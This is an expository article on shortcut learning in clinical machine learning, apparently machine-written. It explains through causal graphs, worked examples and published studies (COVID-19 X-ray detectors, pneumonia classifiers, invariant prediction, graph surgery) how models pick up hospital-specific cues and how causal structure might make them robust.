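# Causal arguments for reducing shortcut learning in clinical machine learning and precision medicine

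## Shortcut features and how causal graphs define them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on cues that correlate with the outcome in its training data but not elsewhere. In medicine, such a cue may be a mark that one hospital's technicians leave on X-rays, the electronic noise of a particular scanner, or a treatment that patients receive only after diagnosis. A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. If it has learned a shortcut, it can perform very well on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data but much worse at another hospital. The same problem arises in precision medicine, which aims to tailor treatment to individual patients. A genetic or tissue marker may predict disease or drug response in one population but not in another.

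Researchers disagree about how to reduce shortcut learning. Some want to build causal knowledge into models because they expect causes to keep their effects when the setting changes. Others hold that models trained on more data and every available feature do at least as well at new hospitals. A third group uses causal graphs mainly to work out how two settings differ, then chooses a remedy to match. All three positions depend on a way to tell shortcuts from legitimate predictors.

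### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar detector and tested it on images from other hospitals. Like the earlier groups, they took the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different places. The 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific publications, while the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Any systematic difference between the two sets of images therefore coincided perfectly with the disease.

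The network did well on images from these sources that were not used in training. It lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, and the laterality markers that technicians use to indicate the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

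A saliency map is weak evidence by itself, so the team altered the images by swapping the laterality markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The marker style more common among infected patients raised the predicted odds of the disease and the other style lowered them. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, apparently because technicians at the two sources had positioned patients differently.

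DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap, which is evidence against network size as the cause. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since X-rays in publications tend to show visible lung damage, whereas the Spanish hospitals had relied on laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. They also trained a network on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative X-rays came from one region. It too performed well on Spanish X-rays and badly on the other dataset.

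They found that differences in patient positioning carried over from the first dataset to the second, so part of the performance the network retained in Spain may have come from a cue with no medical meaning. This complicates the usual advice to test a model at another hospital. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the network's performance.

### Open paths, confounders and colliders

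A marker style and a cloudy patch on the lung both correlate with COVID-19 in such data. What separates them is how the correlation comes about, and epidemiologists describe that with a causal graph. This is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow means that changing one variable changes another, and in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A small graph for pneumonia might contain these paths:

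- pneumonia → lung opacity
- calcium in the aorta ← age → pneumonia
- pneumonia → hospital admission ← appendicitis

Lung opacity, the whitening of lung tissue on an X-ray, is an effect of pneumonia. It is called an anti-causal feature because a model that uses it to predict pneumonia predicts a cause from its effect. Most diagnosis from images works in this direction. Age is a causal feature because it raises the risk of pneumonia. Calcium in the aorta neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, but the two correlate because old age makes both more likely. Age is therefore a confounder, a common cause of an input and the outcome that makes them correlate without either causing the other. Among patients who are all seventy, the calcium would give no further information about pneumonia. Statisticians call this restriction conditioning on age, and it closes the path that links calcium to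 pneumonia through age.

Hospital admission, by contrast, is a collider because two arrows meet at it, and a collider blocks its path until someone conditions on it. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 have pneumonia, 100 have appendicitis, and the two diseases are independent, so 10 people have both. The pneumonia rate is then 10% both with and without appendicitis. Suppose also that the hospital admits everyone who has either disease and no one else. Of the 190 inpatients, 100 have appendicitis, and 10 of those have pneumonia. The other 90 all have pneumonia, since they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained only on inpatients would treat appendicitis as very strong evidence against pneumonia.

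The general rule is that a path is open if the analyst has conditioned on every collider along it (or on some effect of that collider) and on none of the path's other variables. Two variables joined by an open path are normally statistically associated.

### Bellamy, Hernán and Beam's classification

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, used open paths to define what a shortcut is. Their example is a healthcare system with four hospitals, which treat different shares of COVID-19 patients and put different watermarks on their X-rays. Infection changes the lungs, and so produces opacity. It also affects which hospital a patient goes to, and the hospital determines the watermark. A developer trains a model on the four hospitals and then uses it at a fifth, which prints no watermark. The inputs to such a model fall into three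 groups:

- **Non-shortcut features** connect with the outcome only through open paths that are the same in training and in use. Lung opacity is one, since infection clouds the lungs at any hospital.
- **Shortcut features** connect with the outcome through at least one open path that holds in training and not where the model is used. The watermark is one.
- **Irrelevant features** have no open path to the outcome in the training data. The number of a patient's ribs is one.

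The definition requires at least one unsound path to the outcome, so a feature that also has a sound path still counts as a shortcut. The overall brightness of an X-ray would be an example if it depended on both the state of the lungs and the settings of one hospital's scanner. Deleting such a feature removes real information along with the shortcut.

Bellamy and colleagues also drew three causal structures that can produce a shortcut. In the first, the feature is an effect of the outcome, as in the watermark case, where the chain from infection through hospital to watermark does not hold at the fifth hospital. In the second, the feature and the outcome share a cause in the training setting only. For example, residents of a polluted district might have more asthma and go to a clinic with an old scanner. The scanner's image quality would predict asthma there, but not in a town where everyone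 uses the same machine. In the third, the feature causes the outcome in one setting but not in the other. If a ward has contaminated ventilators, being on that ward causes pneumonia, but the ward with the same number in another hospital may be harmless. Because a causal feature can be a shortcut, restricting a model to causes is not enough to avoid shortcuts.

They did not present the three structures as a complete list, and mentioned that paths through colliders could also produce shortcuts. The appendicitis example is one such shortcut. The negative association exists among inpatients and would vanish at a clinic that X-rays everyone who walks in.

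By this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. For example, doctors insert chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, a condition in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The tube would still predict pneumothorax on wards full of treated patients, both at the hospital where the model was trained and at others. But in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, the same model could miss the people who most need the diagnosis. The tube is therefore a shortcut in the emergency department and an ordinary predictor on the wards, although even there a model that detects a pneumothorax after a doctor has treated it is of little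 use.

Developers also cannot tell from the training data alone which predictors are shortcuts. As the dataset grows, chance correlations fade and the model discards irrelevant features. But opacity and watermark both stay associated with COVID-19 however many X-rays the four hospitals add, because they differ in whether that association holds at the fifth. Bellamy and colleagues therefore argued that causal knowledge is the only way to distinguish the two. They recommended that developers specify the settings in which they expect to use a model, ask experts which features would be shortcuts there, and remove those features before training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks.

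This argument is strongest for a single pooled dataset. When the records show which hospital each patient came from, a developer can at least see that some relations differ between hospitals. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that the three researchers discuss, tries to exploit such differences without a causal graph. Their own remedy also works only if experts can name the shortcut. They conceded that scanners from different manufacturers leave signatures in X-rays that no human eye can see, and nobody can crop those out. They also acknowledged that their definition does not specify how far a path may change before it stops counting as the same path. For example, even lung opacity will predict COVID-19 somewhat less well at a clinic that sees mild cases.

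### Domains, measures of performance and kinds of shift

A domain is a setting from which data come, such as one hospital, scanner, period or population. In-domain performance is how well a model does on new data from the domains that supplied its training data, and out-of-domain performance is how well it does on data from any other domain. A relation or error rate is invariant if it stays the same across domains. Invariance matters in this field because a theorem links it to causal relations. Most clinical models come from standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, in which the developer pools the training data and fits the model to minimise its average error on them. This procedure does not penalise shortcuts, because any cue that lowers the average error improves the fit.

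The most common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome.

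Any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use is a shift. With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, the main kinds are these:

- In **covariate shift** the mix of inputs P(X) changes and the risk for given inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same, as when a new hospital sees older patients who have the usual risk for their age.
- In **concept shift** P(Y | X) changes, so that the same inputs imply a different risk, for example because the new hospital applies a stricter definition of the disease.
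- In **label shift** the frequency of the outcome P(Y) changes and its appearance P(X | Y) stays the same: the disease is more common but looks no different.
- In **anti-causal shift** the inputs are effects of the outcome and P(X | Y) changes, so that the disease leaves other traces than before. A new watermark is a case of this.

These kinds overlap because Bayes' rule relates the quantities. For example, a finding might appear on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. In the two largest datasets used by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% and 1.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia. A patient with the finding would have an 81% probability of pneumonia at the first rate and a 9% probability at the second. Changing only P(Y) therefore changes P(Y | X). A model that still predicted 81% at the second hospital would overstate the risk ninefold, even though its AUC would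 be the same at both hospitals.

### How much shortcuts inflate performance

Zech and colleagues gave an early and still clear demonstration of shortcut learning, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A neural network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

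Zech and colleagues compared the joint network's AUC of 0.931 with that of a model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. That model still had an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH, so the hospital alone ranks the sick patient first in 73% of random pairs. Most of the other pairs are ties, which count as half. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital can't help, the joint network had AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733. Networks trained on a single hospital had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own hospital's patients. Almost all of the apparent gain from pooling therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

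A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The laterality markers helped, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one group of images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia rates differed between the departments (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model for use at one hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

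To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, the team assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
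| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on in-domain data. As the hospital became more informative, the network's in-domain AUC rose and its out-of-domain AUC fell further below it. The in-domain inflation is well established by these results. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the best and worst results overlap. The study is also hard to read as a warning against pooling, because the joint network from the main experiment had the highest AUC in Indiana despite the shortcut. Its AUC was 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks from single hospitals, though these intervals are wide as well.

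The study also measured calibration, and the results were worse. A calibration slope of 1 means that outcome rates rise in step with predicted risks. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and used at NIH, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and used at Mount Sinai. Much of this miscalibration would have happened without any shortcut, because disease rates differed between the two hospitals.

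*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader estimate, based on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. The datasets included X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and discharge summaries. The average AUC was 0.87 on new data from the training source and 0.68 on matching data from elsewhere. For COVID-19 on X-rays, it fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

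Ong Ly and colleagues attributed much of the loss to shortcuts, based on a test with shuffled data. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, the time points of each recording, and the letters and words of each text, so that no doctor could make a diagnosis from the result. A network trained on the shuffled data should do no better than chance, unless something other than anatomy or meaning predicts the outcome, such as the overall balance of dark and bright pixels that a certain scanner produces. The average AUC on shuffled data was 0.73. The researchers then estimated out-of-domain performance by subtracting the shuffled-data AUC from the ordinary in-domain AUC and adding 0.5. On average, this estimate was 0.04 too low, whereas the ordinary in-domain AUC was 0.20 too high.

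The test assumes that whatever survives shuffling has no medical value, which isn't strictly true, since pneumonia makes an X-ray whiter. But the networks trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on average on shuffled data from other sites, so what they had learned was almost useless elsewhere. A more serious problem is that the test measures what a network could learn from a dataset, and the ordinary network, trained on intact data, may have relied on something better. For electrocardiograms, the shuffled data gave an AUC of 0.88, close to the 0.90 from intact recordings. The formula predicted 0.52 at another site, but the ordinary network scored 0.70 there. For CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, the AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77 and 0.76 on two other collections, although the formula predicted 0.72. The average loss of 0.20 covers very uneven cases, and shortcuts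 probably account for less of it than the formula suggests.

How researchers assemble a dataset seems to make a large difference to the shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to search COVID-19 datasets for particular shortcuts. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result of this kind applies only to the shortcuts tested for.

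Buying the same machine for every hospital does not solve the problem either. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined photoacoustic imaging, a young technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They compared four devices of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and worn or faulty sensors. For the two devices with patient data, they corrected the images for known defects, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. With only a patch of tissue three millimetres wide, the AUC was 0.98 using the full range of laser wavelengths and 0.74 using a single wavelength.

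Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the device correlated with the disease in the training data. Networks trained without this correlation performed about equally well however devices and patients were paired in the test data. With a moderate correlation in training, the AUC held up only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and it fell steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. With a perfect correlation, the network classified every patient on one device as sick and every patient on the other as healthy. The design resembles that of Zech and colleagues' five cohorts. In both studies the experimenters set the correlation themselves, which leaves little doubt about what caused the failure.

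By contrast, evidence on the large general-purpose models that now answer medical questions comes mostly from examinations and benchmarks. Gu (2025) stress-tested leading models in a preprint, an earlier version of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The models often answered correctly even after the testers had removed key inputs, but slight changes to the prompt could make them err. Some also gave convincing but flawed reasoning. A correct answer to a question about a missing image suggests that the benchmark does not measure the ability it is named for. It does not prove that the model used a shortcut in the causal sense, because the written case history may contain good evidence for the diagnosis.

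A later test was more favourable to the models. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5 the 839 valid questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly. A classifier that used only surface features of the questions got 34.4%, about the same as always picking the longest answer, and those features had no clear association with the models' success. The models did worse on questions with images, and considerably worse still when the image was missing, so the images helped. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Neither study tested a model in a hospital, where relying on a shortcut would harm patients.

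### Why performance drops without a shortcut

In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) started from a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which covered a longer period, up to January 2022. The virus, the patients and the reasons for taking an X-ray may all have changed in the meantime. A hospital's watermark is not an obvious explanation, because both sets came from the same institution. The researchers also examined whether the original division of the data into training and test patients had affected the result.

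Case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital sees and how ill they are, can lower an AUC even if a model uses only sound medical signs. Suppose a model tells severe pneumonia from healthy lungs with an AUC of 0.95 and mild pneumonia from healthy lungs with an AUC of 0.70. Its overall AUC is 0.825 at a hospital where half of the pneumonia cases are severe and the rest are mild, but 0.75 at a second hospital where only one in five is severe. The model is the same at both hospitals, as is the relation between the disease and the X-ray at each level of severity. Cropping images or retraining for invariance would not help, because the AUC is lower only because the second hospital has more mild cases, which are harder to detect.

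Zech and colleagues reported such differences in their own data. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The outcome was also defined differently. Their software for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal standard than the one behind the labels at the other two sites. A network that accurately reproduces one hospital's standard can appear to make mistakes when judged by another's. Changes in measurement have similar effects. If a new laboratory method gives readings 10% higher for the same blood, a model with a fixed threshold will flag more people, even though the substance being measured is as good a predictor as before.

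These differences can also raise a score. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on all of a hospital's images, with unreliable labels, might do better on an outside dataset for which a physician has picked clear examples of sick and healthy patients. These easier cases could offset the loss of a shortcut, so the AUC at the new hospital would not drop.

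## The case for building causal structure into prediction models

Hospitals differ in their scanners, admission rules and prescribing habits, but smoking damages lungs in much the same way everywhere. Advocates of causal prediction models want a model to rely on causal relations like this one, because these should still hold at a hospital the developer has never seen. They first set out which relations should stay fixed when the setting changes, then use this to derive a guarantee about a model's worst error.

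### Why an outcome keeps its relation to its causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give the best-known statement of the first step in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They consider an outcome, which they call the target, and all its direct causes, meaning the variables with an arrow straight into it in the causal graph. If someone intervenes on other variables in the system but not on the target itself, "the conditional distribution of the target given the direct causes will not change". Suppose salt intake and kidney function were the only direct causes of blood pressure. A campaign that halved salt intake would lower average blood pressure, but people with a given salt intake and kidney function would have the same spread of blood pressures as before.

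Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote about it in 1943. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, explain the intuition that a causal mechanism is "a property of the physical world" and does not depend on what goes into it. The relationship from effect to cause lacks this stability. For example, the probability that a patient with a cloudy X-ray has pneumonia changes with how common pneumonia is.

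The principle requires all the direct causes, and Peters and colleagues point out that it can fail when some are missing. If a model used only salt intake and was then applied at a hospital specialising in kidney disease, patients there would have higher blood pressure than the model predicted. The principle can also fail with indirect causes. Living near fast-food restaurants might raise blood pressure by increasing salt intake, but this relation would weaken if the restaurants used less salt.

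Peters and colleagues also used the principle in reverse, to search for causes. Their method tests whether each set of inputs has the same relation to the outcome in all recorded domains, then keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes. If the assumptions hold, the chance that it selects any false cause is at most 5%, or whatever level the analyst picks. Bühlmann reports a trial on yeast, with 160 measurements from ordinary cells and 1,479 from strains in which experimenters had deleted a single gene. Among 6,170 genes, the method found eight causal links, and deletion experiments confirmed six of them as strong effects. This is decent support for the principle, although it comes from a system where experimenters control the changes. The small number of links also shows how cautious the method is, which is a drawback for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that if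 all the domains are identical, the method selects no inputs, even though the best predictor would use all of them.

### The smallest worst-case error

The second step concerns a developer who does not know where a model will end up. Let F be the set of domains in which someone might use it, and let Yᵉ and Xᵉ be the outcome and the inputs in domain e. A linear model multiplies the inputs by a list of coefficients, b. For each b there is some domain where the model does worst, and a cautious developer picks the b for which that worst result is least bad:

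min over b of [ max over e in F of E( (Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)² ) ]

Here E(…) is the average, so the expression inside the square brackets is the largest mean squared error in any domain. Bühlmann explains that the solution is the causal model, which gives each direct cause its true effect and every other input a coefficient of zero. This result depends on three assumptions:

- Every direct cause of the outcome is among the measured inputs, with no hidden confounder.
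- The outcome's own mechanism does not change, so the same causes produce the same risk in every domain.
- The shift acts only on the features, and reaches the outcome through them if at all.

The result holds because the causal model's only error comes from random variation in the outcome that the causes don't explain, and this variation is the same size in every domain. Any other model gives at least one input the wrong weight. Since F contains shifts of every size, for any limit on the error there is a domain where that input varies enough to exceed it. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also proved a version for nonlinear models, which applies to any set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is invariant, whether or not the inputs are causes.

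Each of the three assumptions can fail in a clinic, and a model built on causes can then go wrong too. Electronic health records often leave out causes such as diet or past exposure to smoke, and Bühlmann calls hidden confounding perhaps the most prominent violation. The mechanism changes if a hospital defines the outcome differently, as Mount Sinai did for pneumonia. The shift could also act directly on the outcome, as when a new strain of a virus makes everyone sicker regardless of age and medical history.

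A developer also cannot fully check the assumptions in advance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that the training data can refute invariance across the training domains but not invariance in a new domain. They believe that nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen domain without assuming some invariance there. If so, the problem isn't specific to causal models, since a developer who pools all the data and uses every feature is also assuming something about the next hospital. Proponents of causal models claim that their assumption is more plausible because it concerns biology.

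The theorem's worst case covers shifts of unlimited size, including those caused by policies that no hospital would adopt. Some methods, such as anchor regression, protect only against shifts up to a chosen size and so give up less accuracy.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows what a causal model gains and what it gives up. Let C be a cause of a disease, such as exposure to smoke, and let Y be the severity of the disease. Let M be a marker that depends on severity, such as the number of blood tests that doctors order. All three are measured relative to an average patient, so they can be negative. The equations are

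Y = C + e and M = aY + u,

where C and the noises e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number a depends on hospital policy. In the training hospital a = 1, so sicker patients get more tests. Where a = 0 the tests have nothing to do with severity, and where a = −1 the hospital spares its sickest patients and tests the others more.

A model that predicts Y with C alone is off by e. Its mean squared error is therefore 1 at every hospital.

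Using M as well helps in training. There M = C + e + u, so M − C equals e + u. The two noises have the same variance, and the best guess of e is half of their sum, or (M − C)/2. Adding this to C gives the prediction (C + M)/2. At a hospital with some other value of a, this prediction is off by

Y − (C + M)/2 = [ (1 − a)C + (2 − a)e − u ] / 2.

C, e and u are independent with variance 1, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

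[ (1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1 ] / 4 = (a² − 3a + 3) / 2.

The last column of the table gives the error, 1/(1 + a²), of the best predictor someone could fit with plenty of data from that hospital.

| Hospital policy a | Error using C alone | Error using (C + M)/2 | Lowest possible error with C and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
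| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The two models are equally good when (a² − 3a + 3)/2 = 1, or a² − 3a + 1 = 0, which gives a = (3 ± √5)/2, about 0.38 and 2.62. The model with both inputs is better between these values, and the causal model is better outside them.

This example supports both sides of the debate. Supporters of causal models will point to the bottom row, where using the marker makes the error three and a half times that of the causal model. That error has no upper limit, because it grows with the square of a. The same is true of any model that gives M a fixed nonzero weight, so the model that uses C alone has the smallest worst-case error. Opponents will reply that the link between severity and testing would have to weaken by more than half, or more than double, before the causal model had the smaller error, and that leaving out the marker doubles the error at hospitals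 like the first one.

If hospitals' values of a have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the average error of (C + M)/2 is (1 + s²)/2, so using both inputs is better on average unless s is greater than 1. But if the values of a average 0 across hospitals, the causal model is better on average whatever their spread. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general result for systems of this form, in which one extra input is an effect of the outcome and its strength varies at random between domains. If the strengths average zero, pooling the data and using every input is never better on average than using the invariant model. Otherwise, the invariant model is better once the spread is large enough. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence about how much real hospitals differ and in which relations.

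### Stable predictors that include effects of the disease

Using only causes as predictors would rule out most diagnosis from images, which relies on effects such as lung opacity. But effects can be safe to use, as a small change to the example above shows. Suppose there is a second marker, N = Y + v, where v is another independent noise term with variance 1 and hospital policy does not affect N. N might be a protein that the diseased tissue releases. The predictor (C + N)/2 has an error of 0.5 at every hospital, half that of C alone. A developer who knows that policy affects M but not N can keep N and drop M.

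Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University has developed this idea into a method. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, ask the developer to draw a causal graph and mark the mechanisms that will probably vary. They call a predictor stable if it does not depend on those mechanisms. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk to the heart. The arrow from smoking to aspirin is unstable because each hospital has its own prescribing policy:

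- lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin
- lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin, where the second arrow is unstable

A model with standard training would learn to treat aspirin as a sign of smoking, and therefore of cancer. This would make its predictions unreliable at a hospital that prescribes aspirin to different people. Dropping aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because aspirin relieves chest pain, so how strongly chest pain indicates cancer still depends on who has taken aspirin. No subset of the recorded inputs gives stable predictions across hospitals, so a developer who can only add or drop inputs has to drop them all and give every patient the same average risk.

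Subbaswamy and colleagues instead calculate what the risk would be if someone had assigned aspirin to patients without regard to smoking. In the graph this deletes the arrows into aspirin and leaves the others, so they call the method graph surgery. For given levels of pain and aspirin use, the risk is then proportional to

P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of the patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, 40% and 10% do. A patient without pain has a 2.7% risk of cancer if she takes no aspirin and a 6.9% risk if she does, since the drug may be hiding the pain. The predictor uses aspirin to interpret the symptom, but not as a clue to whether the patient smokes. These risks stay the same under any prescribing policy, as long as the cancer rate and aspirin's effect on pain don't change.

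Surgery is not always possible, because when the graph contains hidden variables, the training data may not be enough to calculate the risk after the intervention. Subbaswamy and colleagues' algorithm checks whether the data are enough, and they proved that it fails only if no stable predictor of this type exists. They also proved that surgery works in every case where selecting inputs works, and in some others. It can also work when the mechanism of the outcome itself changes, which the min-max result rules out, provided the effects of the disease stay the same.

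*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) compares ways of making a predictor stable. Selecting inputs is the crudest, because it often blocks sound paths along with unsound ones. Surgery on a variable deletes all the arrows into it. A third technique can delete a single arrow by estimating what a variable would have been if one of its causes had been different. The finer techniques keep more information but need stronger assumptions. In linear systems with normally distributed noise, any stable predictor has the same error in every domain, as C did above.

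These researchers acknowledge that limiting a model to stable inputs can make it less accurate. Their 2019 paper measures this loss on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme, with the four seasons as domains. A model that used all the weather data had a median squared error of 37 on new data from its training season, against 41 for a model limited to humidity and wind speed, the inputs that a statistical test had picked as stable. In the other seasons the unrestricted model also had the lower average error, 51 against 58, but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model, and its worst results were extremely poor. The statistical test used some data from all four seasons, which should have favoured the stable model, and developers have no such data from an unseen hospital.

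Graph surgery had mixed results on the same records in the 2018 paper, where the team had to guess the graph. It had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests. In the third season of the second year, however, its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression, the largest error of any method in any test. A guarantee about the worst case depends on the graph being accurate.

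There is also some doubt about which stable inputs to use. Using all of them keeps the most information, but *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) found that this does not always give the smallest worst-case error. The paper gives a condition on the causal graph under which it does.

### What transportability theory adds

Saria's group took its diagrams from transportability theory, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. The theory concerns how to combine experiments and records from several settings to answer a question about another. It uses selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra square nodes that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between settings. A relation that is independent of all the square nodes carries over to the new setting without adjustment, and a stable predictor is such a relation.

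Other relations carry over only after a correction, and the theory provides rules for finding it. For example, suppose two hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients, and at both, 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients develop a complication. At the first hospital, half the patients are older and the overall rate is 12.5%. The second hospital has recorded no complications yet, but 80% of its patients are older. Weighting the same two risks by the new ages gives an expected rate of 17%. If a square node pointed to the complication, the risks for each age group might also differ, and the second hospital would need to collect its own outcome data. The diagram therefore shows which data a developer needs from a new hospital. A stable predictor needs none, but it leaves out everything that varies between hospitals.

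The theory can also show that no correction exists. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that such negative results hold only if the developer's assumptions are all constraints on a causal graph. Neural networks can exploit other regularities in the data, and these might be enough for good performance at a new site without any causal knowledge. The theory alone therefore doesn't prove that a robust model has to be causal.

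### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind set out to prove this without assuming that the model reasons causally. They study agents, which are any systems, including classifiers, that observe some variables and then make a decision that is scored by a known rule. An agent's regret in a domain is the gap between its average score and the best achievable average score there. The shifts are interventions that change a variable by a fixed rule, such as adding a constant or setting it to one value, and random mixtures of such interventions.

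The theorem applies to problems in which the best decision is not the same in every domain. If an agent makes the best decision under every such shift, then in almost all of these problems, someone who knew only its decisions could reconstruct the causal graph of all the variables that affect the score, along with their probabilities. The proof mixes different shifts in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision changes. These proportions determine the probabilities one by one. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent that adapts well to enough shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design or training.

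They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, but she can still judge their risks well if she knows how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that matched her across a wide range of such changes would need similar knowledge.

The theorem shows much less about an ordinary risk score, which applies one formula everywhere. The agent in the theorem learns which shift has occurred and changes its decisions accordingly. In the worked example, such an agent would use (C + M)/2 in the training hospital. On learning that another hospital had reversed its testing policy, so that a = −1, it would switch to (C − M)/2 and again have an error of 0.5. It could do this only if it knew how the policy affects the marker. The fixed score C has an error of 1 at both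 hospitals, so it is robust in the min-max sense but does not adapt. The theorem also applies to a score that is given no information about the shift, if its regret is low in every domain. However, a single formula will rarely meet that condition, because the best decision varies between domains.

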